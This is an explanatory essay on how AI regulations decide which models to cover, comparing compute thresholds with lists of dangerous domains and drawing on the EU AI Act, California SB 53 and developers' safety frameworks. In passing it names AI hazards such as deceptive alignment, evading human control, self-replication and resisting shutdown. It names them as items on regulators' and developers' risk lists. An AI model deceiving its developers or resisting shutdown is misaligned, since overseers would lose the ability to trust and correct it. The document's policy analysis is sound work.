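# Unanticipated hazards and the case for general-capability triggers in AI regulation

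## How AI rules decide which models to cover

In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), a trigger is the condition that brings a model under a rule and gives its developer extra duties. Most models never meet one. A company that trains a small system to sort invoices has few duties beyond ordinary law, while a company that trains one of the largest language models may have to test it for dangerous abilities, notify a government and report serious accidents. Regulators have mainly tried two ways to tell such companies apart. A general-capability trigger uses a broad proxy for how powerful a model is, such as the amount of computation that went into it, whatever the model is for. A proxy is a quantity that regulators can measure and that tends to rise with something they cannot. A domain list names dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and gives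 each its own test or threshold. The choice between the two matters most for unlisted hazards, which are serious ways of causing harm that are on no domain list in force when they first appear.

General triggers are common outside AI. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the most detailed defence of such triggers for AI, cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. A platform with 44 million users may be just as harmful, but the threshold only determines which platforms must make that assessment.

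Which models a rule covers is also a separate question from what developers must do and what everyone is forbidden to do, and the EU's AI Act distinguishes all three. Its ban on social scoring has applied to systems of any size since February 2025 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers must also evaluate a model for large-scale risks, but only if it is above a trigger. Prohibitions rarely concern the model itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the EU, and found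 that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

Crossing a trigger does not mean that a model has failed a safety test. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using compute thresholds only as an inexpensive initial filter, to select models for closer examination and not to decide which safeguards they need. The paper distinguishes compute thresholds from two other kinds. A capability threshold describes an ability beyond which a system poses too much risk without further safeguards. A risk threshold states directly how much harm, at what probability, is too much. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Estimates of risk from AI are still too unreliable to base decisions on directly,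 so the paper recommends that companies use them mainly to help set capability thresholds.

### Training compute and its link to risk

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The figure is a total over the whole training run and says nothing about speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one NVIDIA A100, an AI chip with a peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running flat out for a week performs

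312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. To reach it, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week or about 1,000 for a year, and more in practice because chips seldom run at peak speed. At 2024 rental prices, and on assumptions that Heim and Koessler call optimistic, the computing for a run of that size cost about $7 million, and for a run of 10^26 about $70 million. These figures exclude staff and earlier experiments.

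Regulators use training compute mostly because it is convenient. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while there is still time to secure the premises. The company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model or its data. It is also hard to manipulate. With a given algorithm, training with less compute produces a weaker model, but a developer might be able to deliberately lower a model's score on a particular benchmark while keeping most of its abilities.

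People disagree about what should count as training compute. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts everything done to enhance a model before release, such as generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest run. They note that later enhancements can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, but fine-tuning usually uses about 1% of the compute of pre-training, so counting it would hardly change the total. The 1% figure dates from 2024. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, which weakens the case for leaving it out.

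Compute interests regulators because of a chain of three correlations, not because a large number of operations is harmful in itself. The first correlation is between compute and test loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data it did not see in training. Researchers trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. They call these patterns scaling laws. The laws are observations about past models, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result.

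The next correlation, between loss and capability, is weaker. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, but on some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them up further. Other abilities seem to improve suddenly. This can be partly due to scoring, because a test that accepts only the exact answer to an arithmetic problem gives no credit to a model whose answers are getting steadily closer.

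How much risk a model's capabilities create depends heavily on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, whether the same ability helps defenders more than attackers, and whether hospitals, banks and power grids can absorb a failure. Two equally capable models can carry quite different risks if one reaches the public a year later, after defenders have caught up.

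If each of the three correlations were 0.8, for example, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear chain would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Nobody has measured the real values, but it is clear enough that the correlation weakens with each step, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They therefore want compute to decide which models receive scrutiny. Apart from a few precautions that a developer could later drop, they want the results of that scrutiny to decide the safeguards.

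### Other proxies, and the domain list

A composite benchmark score combines a model's results from many tests on one scale. It reflects capability more directly than compute, which measures what went into the model, so regulators don't have to infer capability from compute. But nobody can know the score before training ends, and benchmarks go out of date as models reach top scores on them. *Recital 111* treats compute as one of several approximations of capability and calls for benchmarks to supplement it.

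A regulator can also decide which models to cover by comparing them with the most advanced ones. The AI Act takes this approach in the European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines high-impact capabilities as those "that match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A relative standard needs no updating because it rises as the best models improve. However, a model can drop out of scope when a competitor releases a better one, even though the original model is as dangerous as before. The regulator also needs to know what competitors' models can do.

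The Act pairs this moving definition with a fixed threshold. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, the definition and the threshold roughly coincided, because the best models had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. But the compute of notable models had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest training runs grow tenfold in about twenty months. Unless the threshold is raised, it will come to cover models well behind the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler read the definition as requiring such updates.

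The safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves usually rely on domain lists. Koessler and colleagues cite the 2023 policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which matched specific model capabilities to specific safety measures. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without mitigation. They could base the thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and the companies that had set thresholds by then had chosen capabilities. This choice makes sense because if evaluators find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company knows both the danger and which safeguard to build. It could not learn either from a compute figure. However, somebody must have thought of the domain beforehand and devised a test for it.

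A rule can combine the two methods. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower threshold singles out a domain, as a domain list does, but uses compute to decide which models in that domain are covered. Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense. They noted that evidence for scaling laws in biology was thin, and that specialised biological tools generally needed about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover many developers.

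### The instruments and their status

Few binding rules use any of these triggers. Of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 22% are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they covered requires developers to evaluate their models. Most of the other examples come from the United States, which they did not map.

| Instrument | Trigger | What the developer must do | Status |
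|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(64), 3(65) and 51 | High-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can also designate a model individually | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | In application since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026; threshold unchanged |
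| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences | Notify the government, report security measures and the results of adversarial testing | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; some duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, send the state summaries of risk assessments, report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
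| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models, by training compute | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Developers' own frameworks | Domain lists, with a capability threshold for each domain | Apply the safeguards that match the capability reached | Voluntary |

The EU threshold has not changed, despite several attempts to revise it. The Commission can amend it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own firms, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By February 2026 the Commission had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its list of priorities for the year, according to an internal document (Bertuzzi, 2026,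 *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). Two months later it had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

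That text includes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk applications. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

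California's law is lighter. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A developer above the threshold must mainly disclose how it assesses catastrophic risks, what its assessments found and, within 15 days of discovery, any critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day. New York was then still considering a bill that has since become the RAISE Act.

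### Scope by proxy, harm by list

Several of these instruments set their scope by a general proxy and then list the harms that developers must look for. In California the trigger is compute, but the duties attach to "catastrophic risk", and the bill summary at BillTrack50 gives weapons creation, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model as examples. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the incidents that developers must report, which include deaths or injuries from misuse of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The revoked executive order likewise defined the models it targeted by serious risks to security and public health, and its examples were weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and evasion of human control. The order introduced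 these examples with "such as", so its list was at least open.

The EU definition is broader still. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the reach of the models or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition lists what can be harmed but doesn't specify how, so a novel kind of attack on hospitals would fall within it. On a natural reading of "foreseeable", though, a provider need not have assessed in advance a danger that no reasonable person would have expected.

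A broad trigger helps uncover new hazards only if at least some of the duties it imposes are also broad. Suppose a model crosses a compute threshold and its developer then tests it only for biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Those tests protect the public against a fourth danger no better than a trigger that listed only those three domains would have. Some duties, such as securing the model and telling the regulator that it exists, help whether or not a hazard is listed.

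The argument for general-capability triggers is that they cover hazards nobody has yet listed. Heim and Koessler argue that models beyond the current frontier are the most important to include because they may have unprecedented dangerous capabilities that are hard to predict. If new dangers do tend to appear first in the most capable models, a general-capability trigger brings those models under examination before anyone can identify the danger, whereas a list of hazardous domains covers a new danger only after someone adds it. The two objections are that such a trigger burdens large models that are harmless and that it misses small models that are dangerous, such as a modest system trained for a single hazardous purpose. Both errors are possible with any trigger, and raising the threshold reduces the first but increases the second. In 2024, a compute trigger at 10^24 operations would have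 covered more dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones, than one at 10^26. By July of that year, no developer had officially reported a model that met the 10^26 threshold.

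## The theoretical argument: covering hazards that nobody has listed

In full, the argument for general-capability triggers has five premises:

1. A domain list contains only hazards that somebody has already thought of.
2. New AI models will sometimes bring a severe hazard that is on no list.
3. Such hazards tend to appear first in the most capable models.
4. Extra duties on the developers of those models can reveal a hazard early enough to reduce the harm.
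5. The harm avoided is worth more than the duties cost, including their cost for all the harmless models that the trigger catches.

If all five hold, regulators should place extra duties on the most capable models, whatever their purpose. They could also keep a domain list.

The premise about lists is true almost by definition, and people who draw up such lists do not claim they are complete. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects, and warns that these categories are not exhaustive. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four examples of dangerous capabilities as just a few salient possibilities: making biological or chemical weapons, producing personalised disinformation, carrying out cyberattacks and evading human control.

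Developers usually draw up their lists by threat modelling, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes. Specialists work out plausible ways a capability could lead to harm, set the level at which it would become too dangerous, and design a test for that level. According to the paper, this is feasible for current and near-future models, but for capabilities far beyond them, it is difficult to anticipate even which safeguards would be appropriate.

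A regulator can add to a list, so the main weakness of a list is delay. Anderljung and colleagues considered having an expert regulator write one and revise it as technology and society changed. They thought this would let the regulator learn from experience, but worried that the list might be too rigid for the pace of AI progress, or that regulators would keep widening it until it overburdened developers.

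### The unexpected capabilities problem

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, deals with foundation models, especially those that could threaten public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues argue that these models are hard to regulate partly because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and remain undetected, both during development and after release. They call this the unexpected capabilities problem.

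Particular abilities can improve suddenly even while overall performance improves smoothly. By 2023, researchers had reported such jumps in several language models, for abilities as different as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

Testing cannot fully solve the problem of unlisted hazards, because a foundation model might be good at so many tasks that nobody can test them all. Heim and Koessler point out that even when evaluators know what they are looking for, it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, since slight changes to a prompt can produce very different results. They also warn that a set of capability tests can look more exhaustive than it is and lead people to underestimate the need for a wider risk assessment.

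A model's abilities can also grow after release. Customers fine-tune models on their own data, connect them to search engines and other tools, or build them into larger programs. Some improvements need no technical work. Users found, for example, that models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step. Users also find new failures. Years after OpenAI first released its language model GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do.

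A developer that discovers a dangerous ability only after releasing a model may be unable to withdraw the model. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. This is why Anderljung and colleagues want regulation to begin during development, and to cover models that could have dangerous capabilities as well as those that have already shown them.

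A capability can be unexpected because it arrives earlier than predicted or because nobody had thought of it. The examples of sudden improvement are all of the first kind, since researchers already had tests for arithmetic, word puzzles and Farsi. A domain list can handle a known danger that arrives early, as long as developers run the listed tests on every model that might pose it. The case for covering unlisted hazards rests more on what users discovered after release, and most of those discoveries were harmless. They show that developers do not know everything their models can do, but not how often the unknown capabilities are dangerous.

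### What a regulator can know before training

Compute gives a regulator earlier notice than capability tests, which cannot be run until a model exists. Forecasts of capabilities are not a reliable substitute, since Heim and Koessler considered them highly unreliable in 2024 because forecasters disagreed so much. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also lists early notice among the advantages of compute thresholds, along with their relevance to many risks.

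Capability tests help even less with an unlisted hazard, because no specific test for it exists even after training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could halt dangerous AI development, argues from this that evaluations cannot be the main trigger for a pause, and proposes using them to adjust the compute threshold over time. A pause is a much heavier consequence than the duties in the EU or California, so a crude proxy like compute is harder to justify as its trigger.

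Early notice that a large model is coming doesn't show which new hazard to look for, so it is useful mainly for precautions that work against many dangers. A developer can secure its premises, recruit outside testers, and plan to pause training at intervals to evaluate the model. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest experimenting on small versions of the model beforehand and limiting how far its training compute may exceed that of the largest model known to be safe.

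### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much of the early debate about unexpected capabilities concerned "emergent" abilities. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for abilities that seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones, and many people took this as evidence against forecasting, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026). In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that emergence was largely a "mirage" produced by how researchers scored the tests.

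A calculation shows how scoring can have this effect. Suppose a model must give a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, its expected score is p^5. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score rises from about 3% to 17%, and when p rises by another 0.2, to 0.9, the score rises to 59%. The skill has improved steadily, but the score makes the ability seem to have appeared suddenly.

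Anderljung and colleagues did not think this settled the matter. All-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, because people care whether a self-driving car crashes or a calculation is right. Smoother measures could in principle predict such outcomes, but researchers often don't know in advance which to use. For a wrong answer to a mathematical problem, they could measure how far the number is from the right one or count the mistaken steps that led to it, and the two measures might give different forecasts.

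Later research partly supports both views. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that apparent emergence can be an effect of scoring thresholds or a real break that occurs once a model's loss reaches a certain level. Forecasting has also improved. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicted the task performance of two Llama-2 models from their training compute and the amount of context in the prompt, and its fits held for other models across a thousandfold range of compute. Other researchers have used the loss on one dataset to predict the loss on another, at up to about twenty times the original training compute.

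The most precise forecasts come from small experiments. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and tried to predict when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on an internal component that tracks the preceding word. The models acquired induction in almost exactly the order in which they had formed this component (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The median warning time was about 15% of the training run. But another experiment used an artificial language in which the component was useful for a different reason, and there the component alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not develop. To remove the false alarms, Howe had to combine it with other signs of the mechanism. He limits his claims to small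 models and to named abilities with known precursors.

Outside such controlled settings, compute predicts a model's abilities less well. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with the same compute on different mixtures of data had different abilities, and concludes that predicting task performance directly from compute "is not reasonable". According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple laws when researchers control the training conditions, but training after the initial run makes models trained with similar compute differ widely.

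All these methods forecast an ability that somebody has already named and can measure. Progress in forecasting therefore helps domain lists more than general triggers, because regulators could use it to estimate when to expect a listed danger, but it does little for unlisted hazards. The argument for general triggers also doesn't depend on emergence being real, since an ability that improves gradually will still surprise everyone if nobody is measuring it.

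### Benefits and costs as an inequality

None of this establishes that a general trigger is worth its cost. A simple test is to compare the two sides of an inequality. A general trigger pays if

q × c × d × L > N × k.

Here q is the chance in a given year that a severe unlisted hazard appears. Coverage, c, is the chance that the model in which it first appears is above the trigger. Detection, d, is the chance that the resulting duties reveal the hazard in time to reduce the harm. Hazards that the developer would have found anyway should not count towards d, because the trigger made no difference to them. L is the loss that timely detection averts, N is the number of models the trigger covers in a year, and k is the average cost of the duties per model.

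Take some invented figures. If q is 0.05, c is 0.7, d is 0.2 and L is $10 billion, the expected benefit is

0.05 × 0.7 × 0.2 × $10 billion = $70 million a year.

If the duties cost $1 million per model, a trigger that catches 30 models is worth its $30 million cost, but one that catches 100 models is not worth $100 million. The two sides are equal at 70 models. Changing any factor on the left changes the result, as these further invented cases show.

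| Change from the first example | Expected benefit per year | Worth it for 30 models? | Worth it for 100 models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | Yes | No |
| Hazards are rarer (q = 0.01) | $14 million | No | No |
| The trigger catches fewer of them (c = 0.2) | $20 million | No | No |
| Duties reveal more of them (d = 0.4) | $140 million | Yes | Yes |
| Duties reveal none of them (d = 0) | $0 | No | No |

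Regulators can use the same figures to help decide how low to set a trigger. With q, d and L as in the first example, perfect coverage would be worth $100 million a year, so each additional tenth of coverage is worth $10 million. Suppose a high trigger catches 30 models and already has a coverage of 0.7. Lowering it to catch 100 models costs another $70 million, but even perfect coverage would add only $30 million in benefits, so on these numbers the lower trigger cannot be worth the extra cost.

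The formula leaves out several effects, including deterrence and lost innovation. A developer that expects scrutiny may take more care before anyone examines its model, which favors imposing the duties. A developer may also delay or abandon a useful model to avoid the duties, which counts against them, and k omits that loss because it includes only the cost of complying. Both effects are hard to measure.

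The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows q or L well. Suppose experts think q is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1. The average is about 0.05, as in the first example, so the expected benefit is still about $70 million a year. But the actual benefit is only $1.4 million if the lower figure is right, and $140 million if the higher one is. The trigger is therefore either almost worthless or worth far more than it costs, which the average doesn't show. L is even harder to estimate, because a single extreme catastrophe can dominate the result, and people who disagree about whether one is possible will get very different answers from the same formula. The inequality cannot settle that disagreement, but it shows which quantity they disagree about.

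Regulators have the most control over the right-hand side. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing cruder proxies with less burdensome and less definitive requirements. Notification takes little effort, so a trigger that requires only notification can catch many harmless models without burdening developers much. If the trigger also requires months of specialist testing, developers and regulators need better evidence that the models it catches warrant that testing.

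### Whether unpredictability undermines the threshold

The unexpected capabilities problem also supports an argument against compute thresholds. Sara Hooker co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, though the paper notes that not every author endorses every claim. The following year, she became a leading critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that justifying a threshold scientifically would require predicting how risk increases with compute. Since researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, nobody can say why the line should be at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. None of the policies she examined had explained its choice of threshold.

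As evidence, she notes that scaling laws often give inconsistent results for practical tasks. There are exceptions, such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. But each data point requires an expensive training run, so researchers often fit their curves to fewer than a hundred models, and small errors grow when researchers extrapolate as far ahead as policymakers usually need.

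Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what compute thresholds are for. If a threshold serves only as an initial filter, a regulator needs to know only that a severe new hazard is more likely in a model above the threshold than in one below it, and a rough ordering of models is enough for that. The regulator does not need to know which ability will appear at 10^26 operations.

This reply is sound, but the ordering cannot be too rough. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year and a trigger catches the top 30, again at a cost of $1 million each, with q, d and L as in the first example. If compute had no connection with unlisted hazards, coverage would be 30 in 1,000, or 0.03, and the benefit would be only $3 million. The trigger costs $30 million, so to break even it needs a coverage of 0.3, which means the top 3% of models must account for at least 30% of the chance that a new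 hazard appears. Hazards must therefore be at least ten times as concentrated in those models as they would be by chance, although nobody has to forecast a specific ability. Whether real triggers meet this standard depends on how closely dangerous abilities follow general capability.

An ordering also does not determine where to set the threshold. Hooker is right that researchers have not identified a level at which models become dangerous, but a regulator can justify a threshold in other ways. It can base the threshold on how many models its staff can examine properly, or lower it until examining the next group of models would cost more than the expected benefit. The resulting threshold depends on budgets as much as on science, and governments could be more open about this.

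Anderljung and colleagues suggest another way to choose the threshold. Testers would identify the most capable models shown not to have dangerous capabilities, and the rules would apply only to models that exceed them. The threshold would rise as testers cleared more powerful models. But a model that passes every existing test may still have a dangerous ability that nobody has listed, so clean results are weaker grounds for raising the threshold than they appear.

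Hooker's own proposal is closer to a general trigger than her criticism suggests. She would replace the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover perhaps the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. She compares it with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with wages. If the index includes overall performance, her proposal is a general-capability trigger with a better proxy. If the index consists mainly of specialised tests, such as those for biological risk, the proposal works more like a domain list and can miss hazards that nobody has listed.

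She also asks governments to state which risks their thresholds are meant to reduce, since otherwise nobody can judge whether the thresholds succeed. A government cannot do this in full for hazards that nobody has identified. That does not fully answer her point, because an appeal to unknown dangers could justify almost any threshold, and no observation could refute it. Past cases provide at least some check. If severe hazards almost never appear outside existing lists, or usually appear first in weaker models, q or c is small and the argument is much weaker.

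### Selecting models and finding hazards

Even a trigger that selects the right models does not find hazards by itself. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 Transformer article, shows how easily a defence of general triggers can overlook this. It defends compute thresholds as a way to handle "anticipated" risks, meaning dangerous abilities that models do not yet have but may soon develop. Developers would test every model above the threshold for known dangers such as help with bioweapons, cyberattack and self-replication, and regulators would restrict only the models that showed these dangers. If the next generation of models passed the tests, the threshold could rise.

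This is a good argument for using compute to decide who must run expensive tests. Without a threshold, start-ups might have to run them on models that almost certainly have no dangerous abilities. But the tests still cover only listed hazards. For an unlisted hazard, which testers could find only by chance, d is close to zero, and so is the trigger's benefit, however large the other quantities are.

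The EU has tried to require a search for unlisted hazards. Its AI Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to comply with the law. The part on systemic risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. They start from the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk and list the risks that could stem from their model, then consider each risk's nature and sources to decide which are systemic.

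Signatories must draw on varied examples, including major accidents, threats to economic security and concentration of power. A non-exhaustive list of possible sources of risk adds fourteen kinds of capability, among them long-term planning, learning new tasks and controlling physical systems. Signatories must also consider serious incidents, near misses and relevant information about similar models, so a near miss could lead a provider to assess a new hazard before anybody amends the Code.

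However, the search begins with people compiling a list, so it can still miss a hazard that nobody at the company has imagined and no incident has yet revealed. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties as part of analysing risks that the provider has already identified. A tester investigating cyberattacks may notice something unrelated, but the Code does not clearly require anyone to test a model without a particular risk in mind.

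It also allows looser standards for the risks a provider adds. For the four named risks, providers must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For any other risk, they can choose different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This is understandable, since people may not yet know how to measure a new hazard, but it gives a provider more room to conclude that the hazard is acceptable.

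The duty to report serious incidents depends less on foresight, because harm triggers it whether or not anyone had listed the hazard. A provider must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. These reports come too late for the first victims, but they can prevent much of the harm when an incident would otherwise recur. They are of little use against a single sudden catastrophe.

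Reports from many providers could also reveal a pattern that no single company would see, if somebody at the AI Office is looking for one. In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter wrote that the office's staff were exceptional but few and had constant urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following developments in frontier AI and considering what they meant for the office's work. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

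## What case reports show about hazards missing from the lists

Past events provide a rough check on two quantities in the inequality: q, the chance in a given year that a severe unlisted hazard appears, and d, the chance that a trigger's duties reveal it in time. AI companies' own hazard lists are a useful starting point because each version is dated. An addition usually means the company has recognised a hazard, or begun to take it seriously, since the last version. A removal is harder to interpret, because the company still knows about the hazard and has decided to deal with it another way.

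### How the developers' lists have changed

OpenAI's first list, published in December 2023 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, set risk levels from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive", so it promised to search continuously for "unknown unknowns" and asked its Preparedness team to make the case for any new category that emerged. The document also included an illustrative scorecard that rated the risk from unknown unknowns as "low". Because the team could not rate a risk it had not identified, such a rating could only mean that it had found nothing yet.

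| Date | Developer | Added | Removed or downgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First list: catastrophic misuse, autonomous replication | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First list: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First list: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research | |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | AI research | Autonomous replication became a prompt for further testing |
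| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Deceptive alignment | |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | AI self-improvement, previously part of autonomy | Persuasion removed; nuclear, radiological and the rest of autonomy moved to a research list |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | |
| By May 2026 | OpenAI, in a separate document for regulators | Harmful manipulation, loss of control | |

OpenAI (2025) listed persuasion as a category in a February 2025 update for the AI summit in Paris, but the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped it two months later. By then the company counted a harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it judged that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It planned to address persuasion through rules on how its models behave, a ban on using its tools for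 political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the new version's clearer categories, while others, including a former OpenAI employee, raised concerns.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its list. The version it proposed in May 2024 did not include persuasion (Google DeepMind, 2024). The next version added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others (Google DeepMind, 2025). Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation. The company's definition covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the threshold for manipulation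 exploratory and says it may change substantially.

Anthropic also considered persuasion, but left it out of the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. That version named cyber operations as something to investigate but set no threshold for them. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

Three companies knew about the same hazard and made different decisions about it, so persuasion's absence from a list is no evidence that the danger was unanticipated and should not count towards q. The difficulty of measuring persuasion was not decisive either. In 2023 OpenAI had already sketched tests of whether a model's writing changed political beliefs or increased donations to charity. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described experiments that randomly assign people to a model told to steer them, a model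 not explicitly told to do so, or material without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour.

Regulation later put harmful manipulation back on OpenAI's list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, covers all four risks that the Code names. It also sets a much lower threshold for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Both laws use compute to determine which models they cover, so in this case a general trigger did lengthen a company's list. But the addition has had limited effect so far. OpenAI estimates severity and probability before release for the other three risks, while for manipulation it has no capability levels and relies mainly on monitoring after release.

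Companies' criteria for listing a hazard also build in a delay. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five conditions:

1. Somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe by the company's definition.
4. Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with tools available without advanced AI.
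5. The harm is immediate, or impossible to remedy once it occurs.

A hazard that nobody has imagined cannot meet the first two conditions, and a newly noticed one will usually fail the second until researchers develop a test for it. The company's research list partly fills this gap by covering capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Google DeepMind similarly derives its thresholds from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, although it says it keeps assessing whether to add other domains.

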